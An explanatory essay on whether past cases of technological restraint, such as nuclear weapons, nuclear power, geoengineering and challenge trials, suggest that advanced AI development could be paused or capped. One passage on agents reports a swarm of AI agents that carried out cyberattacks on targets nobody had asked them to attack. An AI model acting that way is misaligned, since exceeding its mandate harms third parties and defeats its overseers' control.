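# What past technological restraint implies for forgoing advanced AI

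## What it means to forgo a technology, and what might be forgone in AI

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that an actor could pursue and has reasons to want. Governments, companies and scientists have all practiced it. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. By the end of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), had each proposed some limit on how fast or how far the technology should advance, and some researchers and campaigners wanted development to stop. Past cases of restraint are the main evidence on whether such proposals can work, and people draw opposite conclusions from them.

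### What counts as restraint

The definition excludes technologies that go unbuilt because nobody wants them, which is true of most conceivable machines. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads. The definition also excludes technologies that arrive late because nobody thinks of them. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Maas lists that gap among the candidate cases of restraint, but it was only a delay, because nobody had decided to forgo the shuttle.

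Maas defines restraint as withholding a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, instead collects cases by motive, where an actor passed up substantial value because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor, including harms the actor did not believe in. This excludes a government that cancels a missile because it costs too much. The cases that qualify are the closest to AI, since many of the people who would have to give up advanced AI expect to profit from it and doubt the danger. But the criterion is hard to apply. Maas attributes many cancellations to cost, infighting or diplomatic haggling, finds real concern about risk or international standing in only a few, and admits that the exact reasons are often difficult to determine.

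An actor can stop at different points along the way:

- Research: early recombinant DNA researchers held off on certain experiments in 1974.
- Building: Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times the yield at Hiroshima, stayed on the drawing board.
- Testing: the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.
- Deployment: the United States worked on space-based missile interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles and never put them into service.
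- A single use: treaties ended weather modification as a weapon after the Vietnam War, while civilian cloud seeding went on.

Restraint also varies in how long it lasts. A delay expires after a period of time. A conditional moratorium ends when a stated condition, called its exit criterion, is met. The recombinant DNA researchers, for example, resumed their work once they had agreed on guidelines. A conditional moratorium can be hard to tell from a permanent renunciation, which is never meant to end, because nobody knows whether governments will ever lift some moratoria, such as those on human cloning. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* makes this point about several bans.

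In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls halting AI development "red-lighting" and approving further progress "green-lighting". He thinks restraint should involve repeating the same check at each new level of capability, rather than a single long pause. Such a regime has to include green-lighting, which is awkward to arrange between countries because an international body that evaluates safety may need to see algorithms that each country would rather keep secret.

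A developer can also hold back alone. If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The harder option is to drop out of the race and fall behind. Burning a lead gives a developer only as much extra time as the lead is long, so most of the argument about AI concerns collective restraint, where several companies or states slow down together.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

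Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Making one takes chips, data and methods. The chips are specialized processors, often called GPUs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 of them working together. A few factories make virtually all high-end chips of this kind.

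Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment. An algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the developer sets tasks, scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations these stages require.

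The balance between training stages has shifted quickly. According to Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026), everyone was scaling up pretraining from 2020 to 2023. Fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback arrived in 2022 and 2023, followed by synthetic data and reasoning models, and the focus has since been on reinforcement learning. A 2022 rule that counted only pretraining would have missed much of what came next.

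A finished model is a file of weights. For the top open models, which anyone may download, the weights take up around one terabyte, about the capacity of a cheap external drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and running it (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a single cluster of a few GPUs is enough. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and a state that deleted its copy could not prove to a rival that no others existed.

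Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. "Reasoning" models improve when they run for longer, so capability also depends on the compute used at inference. And researchers keep finding methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. At a factor of 3, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years, and at a factor of 60 it would need fewer than 30 in two years.

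An agent is a model in a loop with software tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats with no person in between. Developers run agents in large groups. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Agents also do AI research. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with shrinking human involvement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that this is starting to happen across the industry and that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

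### The choices, from a general halt to a ban on one use

A general halt would stop all work that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Its advocates at the end of 2026 include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, other researchers at MIRI, and the campaign group PauseAI, whose *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that governments can track chips as they track nuclear materials. They would leave existing products alone. Under the proposal in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book, people would keep their chatbots and self-driving cars, and medical AI would be exempt as long as it stayed under oversight and avoided "dangerous generality".

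MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty to this effect, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Under the plan as Barnett describes it, states would forbid training runs above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that raises general capability. Without the research limits, better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models with compute below the threshold. If a model already existed that could cause catastrophe through inference, the controls would have to cover inference as well.

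A capability ceiling is an agreed level of ability that developers may not exceed, at least until they meet some condition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed ceilings on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the plan as requiring safeguards before each increase in capability. A week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to set the limit.

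Pacing is a milder option that slows the rise in capability so that safety work can keep up, without setting a level at which anyone must stop. Amodei proposed it in September 2026, with placing external evaluators inside each company as the first step, and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Other proposals would restrict certain kinds of AI without limiting AI progress in general. Limits on autonomy would prevent AI systems from making certain decisions or acting unsupervised for long periods. Anthony Aguirre, a prominent advocate of such restrictions, would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability and build "tool AI" instead, according to Carlsmith's summary. Carlsmith suspects that people would lose more this way than Aguirre hopes.

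Bans on particular uses are narrower still. Scholars who want existing treaties and laws to cover AI-enabled weapons favor this approach. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats their work as separate from proposals about AI as a whole.

Each step down this scale may well be easier to agree on than the one before, but Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as halting it, because in every case somebody has to know what the chips are doing. States that will accept less certainty can use less demanding measures, such as legal liability or company reports.

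### The argument from precedent

The pessimistic reading of history runs as follows.

1. Actors gave up technologies that were worth little to them. Advanced AI is worth an enormous amount.
2. Restraint depended on materials that governments could find and control, such as enriched uranium. AI depends heavily on weights and algorithms, which people can copy.
3. The harmful uses were separable from the harmless ones. In AI the same model serves both.
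4. There was a clear point at which to stop, such as a nuclear test. AI improves gradually.
5. Where these conditions are absent, restraint fails.

So nobody will forgo advanced AI.

Much of this has respectable support. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880, which would also have threatened progress in most other technologies. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and gathered the standard objections to the comparison. These are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI has uses across the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that actors other than states do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that AI's development is fast and uncertain. Even Maas, who thinks people underrate restraint, concedes that AI lacks much of what helped in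 past cases. Technologies that a single actor dropped tended to have a single institution in charge, a hostile public, or a long development with no profitable product along the way, whereas AI companies sell each model while working toward the next.

Premise 5 most needs evidence. Past cases might show that the four conditions helped, but showing that restraint cannot happen without them requires a wider set of cases, including some where the conditions were missing, and a reliable account of why people stopped. The next sections test each premise, starting with what the collected cases can establish.

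*Human level AI is not inevitable* (Lovely, 2025) reports that a standard argument inside AI labs is that if they don't build advanced AI, someone less responsible will. This argument is weaker when the rival is holding back, as Carlsmith shows with an example of two countries. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. There is a strong case for rushing if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does best by cheating, whatever the other does. Carlsmith adds, however, that a government that does not believe in the risk may rush regardless.

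The optimistic reply starts by questioning whether technology is inevitable. Lovely recounts that Altman, consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." People have said much the same of technologies that their makers then held back. Maas finds a surprising number of these, and suggests that they are easy to forget because a weapon that nobody built attracts less notice than a new one. Later observers tend to assume that the unbuilt weapon could never have worked, and Maas accepts that they are sometimes right.

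Nuclear technology offers both military and civilian examples. Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, so the spread of nuclear weapons would once have been much easier to call inevitable than superintelligence is now. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* describes nuclear power in 1978 as "supposed to be the power of the future". Hardly anyone then would have predicted that decades would pass without new American plants.

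These examples give good reason to distrust a confident forecast that AI cannot be stopped, but they do not give AI the conditions for restraint that it lacks. Optimists therefore have to dispute the premises, and some do. Borretti argues that frontier AI is far more concentrated than the bomb ever was, with two leading companies in one city, costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and only the United States and China in the race. If so, premise 2 is at least partly wrong for now, although algorithmic progress weakens that concentration every year. Grace disputes premise 1, arguing that an AI that would probably destroy the world when somebody used it is worth no more to its makers than the caviar machine. This argument can persuade only people who believe in the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the real obstacle is that the public does not understand the threat.

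Some skeptics accept that restraint is possible but think it unwise. Hanson, in *This time is always different*, grants that worried people have often blocked big changes, at least in some large region for a time. He objects that those regions have, on average, done quite badly as a result.

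## What the collected cases of restraint can and cannot show

Two projects have collected cases of technological restraint with AI in mind. Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidates, and *Paths Untaken* describes about twenty of them. AI Impacts has a much shorter list and has studied three cases closely. These collections are good evidence that restraint happens, but they can't show how often it works.

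### The two collections

Maas looks for three kinds of restraint: an actor holds back alone, several actors coordinate, or outsiders impose it. He rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to artificial general intelligence, but he calls these ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more investigation. When he discussed the project on the podcast episode *Can we pause AI Development?* (June 2023), the show notes still called his database an "incomplete longlist".

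The cases vary widely. English inventors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet, and the United States gave up Project Westford, which was meant to secure its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. Maas finds this variety useful because it points to ways other than treaties to slow a technology. The sawmills, for instance, suggest that doubt about the law can deter investors.

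AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. It then picks a promising one and works through a standard set of questions, although in October 2023 it still described the guide containing those questions as forthcoming. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* marks three cases as investigated: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose. In each, the value at stake was billions of dollars a year or more.

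AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these studies, with a warning that the writing is more confident than its author:

- Social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulation backs them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator might not have survived as a company.
- Scientists have the most influence early on. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.
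- Limits on deployment also slow development. From about 1970 companies built fewer reactors, so they learned less about building them cheaply, and nuclear power stayed expensive.
- Regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful and get little credit when they approve something good, so they have reason to refuse.

The main doubt about all three cases is whether the people who held back had much to gain by going ahead. If they didn't, they weren't resisting much temptation. Faster covid vaccines, for example, would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by delivering them two months sooner.

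### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Both projects look for cases where somebody held back, which excludes the many attempts at restraint that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway.

Suppose all 160 of Maas's candidates are cases of successful restraint. If people tried and failed to hold back another 40 technologies, restraint succeeded in 160 of 200 attempts, or 80 percent. If they failed 1,440 times, it succeeded in 160 of 1,600, or 10 percent. Both failure counts are made up, but the list of successes would be the same in either case, so we can't use it to choose between them.

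| Assumption about the successes | Success rate with 40 failures | Success rate with 1,440 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 160 candidates are genuine | 80% | 10% |
| Only half are genuine | 67% | 5% |
| All are genuine, and another 160 left no record | 89% | 18% |

Maas worries most about the situation in the last row. He has only publicly documented cases, so he thinks his survey may undercount cases of restraint. He may be right, but failed attempts at restraint also go unrecorded. An engineer whose colleagues ignored a plea to stop probably left no more trace than a weapon that nobody built.

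The middle row matters because motives are hard to establish. The two collections differ on Excalibur, an American plan for a missile-defense laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas includes it among projects that the United States dropped over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which has not investigated the case, lists it with other failures to pursue a valuable technology rather than with resisted temptations. Motives are also unclear in the decline of electric cars after the 1900s. Maas attributes it to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but poor early batteries may explain most of it.

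Whether restraint worked also depends on what one counts. Most states that started or considered a nuclear weapons program abandoned it, so the record is good if one counts countries, but restraint failed if one counts technologies, because the bomb exists. Similarly, medical researchers made challenge trials rare but did not give them up, running at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Partial restraint is worthwhile for nuclear power, because two plants carry about twice the risk of one. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough.

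Finally, a technology that nobody has built yet may still arrive. AI is the best example, since a list of forgone technologies compiled in 1995 could reasonably have included it. Maas's list of abandoned projects includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program to develop "machines that think", which the US military research agency DARPA cut in the early 1990s. AI Impacts lists the "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply.

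The collections still refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, because a few well-documented exceptions are enough to disprove it. Forecasting what will happen with AI requires knowing why particular cases turned out as they did.

### How to carry a precedent over to AI

One way to use a past case is to identify the mechanism that produced restraint, list the conditions it needed, and check whether AI meets each one. If AI doesn't meet a condition, the next step is to look for another case where restraint held without it. People tend to skip this step, but it tests the pessimist's premise that restraint fails without the right conditions. One good counterexample shows that a condition is unnecessary, although restraint may still be harder without it.

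A taboo among researchers held back geoengineering. It worked in a small community that a few prestigious scientists could sway, when few people had built careers on the subject. AI research is huge and many people's careers depend on it, so AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work now.

Nuclear power suggests that restraint does not require a young field. By the 1970s it had operating plants and an established industry, and many countries still blocked new construction. But they did so through regulation and local opposition, and a reactor under construction is easy to recognize. A data center training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine. So the nuclear case introduces a different condition, that the activity be easy to recognize, which AI may not meet either.

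A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* thinks policymakers could restrict nuclear power, despite its huge economic benefits, partly because those benefits were hard to realize. A company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, so support for regulating AI will be harder to win. Challenge trials for covid vaccines may not be a counterexample, because the vaccine makers might not have captured much of the benefit. The trials promised vaccines more than a month earlier, yet the first trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. A convincing counterexample would be a case of restraint where anyone who went ahead could have profited quickly, and none of the three AI Impacts studies clearly describes one.

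### What researchers take from nuclear history

Much of the work that draws historical lessons for AI relies on nuclear technology. Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching academic databases and the web for English-language writing. She excluded writing that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations, so her selection probably favors researchers who find the comparison useful. The works cover military strategy, international institutions, domestic safety rules and early attempts to govern a new technology.

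Some lessons recur. A shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable, as the atomic bomb did between 1944 and 1951. Rivals will not accept a deal that locks in the leader's advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Several works recommend controlling AI chips much as governments control nuclear material. The works on domestic regulation call for developers to prevent harm in advance, and one proposes making them show that risks are below a set limit.

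The researchers disagree on other points, including secrecy. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. In a 2015 study that Hatz reviews, Grace judges his success limited or ambiguous. The philosopher Toby Ord is more skeptical. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, so he expects that an AI developer's key ideas would leak too. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving very little time for a plan that puts off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Other researchers think secrecy damages the trust that cooperation needs.

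The analyses also disagree about whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The model is popular, but most of the analyses stress its limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. One study argues that verification more generally could be reduced to a scale nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments concentrate on chips and prepare early, but many of the others are less hopeful.

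### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a serious attempt at restraint that failed, so a list of successes leaves it out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

The Baruch Plan began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted for the US State Department. The report proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for atomic bombs and run every dangerous activity itself, while countries kept their power plants. The authority would spread its facilities among several nations so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

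Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made its terms tougher. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The United States could have pulled out halfway, having learned valuable information about the Soviet program and given up almost nothing. Days later, the Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months and punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would stay.

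In the final vote that December, ten countries were in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed bombing targets in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, and success might have required Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity between the two countries.

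A failure with this many causes is weak evidence about any one of them, and it does not show that a similar plan would fail between countries of equal strength or under leaders who feared an arms race more than Stalin did. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation and put more weight on how officials behaved along the way. That behavior is more encouraging than the outcome, because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

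The people who debated international control of nuclear weapons in 1946 had just lived through a world war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Governments may have to decide about AI before it does any such visible damage. States also controlled early nuclear technology, and its economic value was still unclear. One difference favors restraint on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946 and that their interests were less opposed.

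### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that many people already have. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argues that tens of firms and countries develop AI, so governments should work on norms of responsible behavior instead of trying to restrict the technology.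 AI as a whole does have that many developers, but frontier AI has fewer, and Borretti counts two leading companies there.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability. They can also learn from it what is likely to fail, and the differences between the nuclear case and AI are informative here. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a way to pause frontier training runs. It cites four historical arrangements in support, but admits that no existing regime governs AI computing power in the way it proposes, and calls for "institutional imagination".

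This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect that nuclear-style controls would work on AI. It also doesn't answer one of Horowitz and Kahn's complaints, that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical measures. Policymakers do use the analogy as a template. The Chinese journal article *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025) traces the idea from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison to UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At the Security Council's first high-level meeting on AI, in July 2023, Guterres called for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA.

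## How much advanced AI is worth compared with technologies that were given up

Some of the technologies that people held back might have brought society trillions of dollars in benefits, so it is wrong to say, as pessimists about restraint often do, that people have given up only what was worth little. That claim is closer to the truth for the companies and officials who made the decisions, since few of them could have kept much of that money. AI companies, however, expect to keep a great deal of the money from advanced AI.

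### What AI earns now and what investors expect

A halt to AI progress would affect today's sales, investors' hopes and national security quite differently, so a single figure for "the value of AI" isn't much use.

AI companies' sales are growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50 percent in three months, to $10 billion in the third quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now bring in most of the company's revenue (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

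OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was more than $10.9 billion, so it spent over two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had gone up in value. Its operating loss was $693 million. Anthropic calls itself profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out the stock it pays to employees and some charitable donations.

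Revenue is also a rough guide to what customers gain. A company that pays for AI presumably expects to get back more than it spends, but it may be wrong, or may be buying mainly because its competitors are.

Investors' expectations for AI far exceed current sales. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). When the company listed its shares on 19 November, it raised a record $81.3 billion, and the share price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, about 25 times its run rate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Run rates also deserve some suspicion, since OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it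 had told investors a month earlier.

Anthropic told investors that its potential market was $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* that analysts regard the figure as much as a marketing claim as a calculation. Such a figure includes everything buyers could conceivably spend on a product, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

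The companies that build data centers also expect AI to be very valuable, judging by how much they spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into capital spending in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year before, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole of 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). These figures measure costs rather than benefits, and some of the money would go into data centers even without AI.

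Most advocates of a general halt would leave existing products alone. A halt would therefore spare most of today's revenue, at least for a while, but wipe out much of the value investors have paid for. It would also leave companies with large bills. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, or eleven years of revenue at the October rate, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects about half of the cost to come due before the end of 2030, and it presumably signed these contracts expecting its sales to keep growing.

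National-security value has no market price, but the world spent around $2 trillion a year on defense as of 2023 (Korzekwa 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*), which gives some idea of what governments will pay for security in general. Much of AI's military value, unlike its commercial value, is an advantage over a rival. If two countries both give up a weapon, each loses an advantage but also faces a less dangerous opponent, whereas giving up a cancer drug leaves patients in both countries worse off. Countries that agree to stop together can therefore keep a good deal of the security value that each would lose by stopping alone, but they still lose the products.

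### Four valuable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts estimated what was at stake in the three cases it investigated. It lists genetically modified crops as a plausible case but has not investigated them or estimated their value.

| Technology | Estimated value | Who stood to gain | Who held it back | How far the restraint reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Countries that warming would harm | Climate scientists and activist groups | Worldwide, including outdoor experiments |
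| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Utilities, their customers, people who breathe coal smoke | Local opponents, then national movements and regulators | Some countries |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for covid | The public and, to a lesser extent, drug companies | Ethics committees and medical regulators | Most countries, though some trials went ahead |
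| GM crops in Europe | None available | Seed companies and farmers | Consumers, campaigners and governments | Mostly cultivation, with imports continuing |

The geoengineering estimate is the value of the climate damage that cooling the planet would avoid. Korzekwa puts the cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. These numbers are very rough and depend on the technology working safely. Nobody knows whether it would, partly because opponents have prevented even small experiments and then cited the lack of safety evidence as a reason to oppose more. The shortage of research is harder to explain than the lack of deployment, which doesn't surprise Korzekwa because warming has not yet become very costly and the cooling would take only months or years to work.

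For nuclear power, the benefits are cheaper electricity and fewer deaths from coal. Korzekwa thinks some countries have lost tens of billions of dollars a year by blocking it, which is above the range in the AI Impacts table, so these estimates may be off by a factor of ten. Opponents stopped California's planned Bodega Bay plant in 1964, and Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, while France kept building them.

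The nuclear case also suggests a reason to distrust the claim that people give up only low-value technologies. When people hold back a technology for decades, it will tend to look less valuable than it would have become otherwise. According to Korzekwa, safety oversight raised the cost of building an American nuclear plant tenfold. Companies that build few plants also get little practice at building them cheaply. A utility today may well find a new reactor a bad investment compared with other power sources, but the high price is largely a result of the restraint, so it isn't good evidence that the United States gave up little.

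Challenge trials differ from the other cases because the estimate is a total for one pandemic instead of a yearly sum. Even a month's delay to a vaccine causes large losses when a disease is killing people and closing businesses around the world. In the United States, the ethics committees that review such trials date from the National Research Act of 1974, and their defenders still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from Black men. People did get their vaccines in the end, but later than they could have, and a temporary pause in AI development would likewise delay its benefits.

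Of the technologies that were given up, GM crops in Europe come closest to offering a quick profit to anyone who went ahead. American farmers had been planting them commercially since the mid-1990s, so seed companies had a finished product and an obvious market in Europe. But they failed to get most of their crops planted there, because consumers distrusted the crops, campaigners organized against them, and governments approved very few. This is decent evidence that concentrated commercial interests can lose. However, European livestock farmers went on importing GM soybeans for feed, so Europe gave up few of the benefits by not growing the crops, and the seed companies went on selling in the Americas.

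So people have forgone technologies of high value to society, if the estimates are even roughly right. Korzekwa noted in 2023 that the sums at stake were large compared with annual funding for AI, then about $100 billion. That comparison is out of date because four companies now plan to spend more than seven times as much in a year. But the estimated benefit of geoengineering is still larger than their planned spending, possibly more than ten times as large.

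### Who would have kept the money

It is harder to show that the people who made the decisions had much to gain. Korzekwa says the real temptation in the AI Impacts cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

Geoengineering does better on this test than one might expect. A large country that would suffer 2 percent of the climate damage would gain $20–200 billion a year and could fund the whole project for $1–10 billion, so it could come out well ahead even if no other country contributed. The spread of the gains across countries therefore doesn't explain why nobody has tried it. A better explanation is that the gains are spread over time and across the population. An official who approved the project would be blamed for any drought that followed, while most of the benefits would arrive decades later without making anyone in particular rich.

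Some of the gains from nuclear power and challenge trials were more concentrated. Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and drug companies spend billions a year on trials. But utilities can't charge people for the deaths and lung disease that nuclear power would prevent.

AI companies can charge for most of what they provide. Korzekwa expected in 2023 that AI's value would be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the labs' revenue since then supports this. The gains also go to a fairly small group of founders, employees, investors, chip makers and cloud companies, who have strong reason to oppose a halt and plenty of money to spend opposing it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so companies far larger than the labs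 have a direct interest in AI sales.

It also matters whether an industry already exists when restraint begins. Opponents of geoengineering faced no workforce or shareholders. Nuclear power had both, but restraint in the United States fell mainly on new plants, so the owners of existing ones could keep selling electricity. AI companies could likewise keep selling their current models if a halt spared those models, but a model can lose customers within months of a better one appearing, while a reactor stays useful for decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter partly to a period of weaker practical quality in its models relative to competitors'.

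That problem would largely go away if every lab stopped at the same time, because no rival could release a better model. Each company would also save the cost of training its next one. If a lab loses as much money as OpenAI does, a universal halt might even improve its finances for a few years, although its investors, who paid for growth, would probably be furious. Stopping alone would cost a lab much more.

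### Whether AI that may ruin its builder is worth building

All of these figures for AI apply only if the technology doesn't destroy its owners. Grace argues on this basis that an AI likely to destroy the world is worth little to its makers. If she is right, giving up such an AI is no great sacrifice, even if its forecast sales are large.

How well this works depends on how likely the disaster is. Let S be the value of everything a builder has already, including being alive, and let G be the extra value that a successful AI would bring. The AI destroys both with probability p. Building it is worthwhile for the builder only if

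(1 − p)(S + G) > S, or equivalently G > S × p / (1 − p).

To be worth building, an AI with a 90 percent chance of causing disaster would have to add nine times what the builder already has. At 50 percent, it would have to double what the builder has. At 10 percent, an improvement of just over 11 percent is enough, and plenty of ambitious people would expect more than that. Grace's argument is therefore very strong for somebody who thinks disaster is likely, but fairly weak for somebody who puts the risk at one in ten.

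Builders also disagree about p. If four companies decide the risk is too high and a fifth does not, the fifth can go ahead and expose everyone to it. The most optimistic company able to build therefore makes the decision, and it may be optimistic because it has misjudged the risk.

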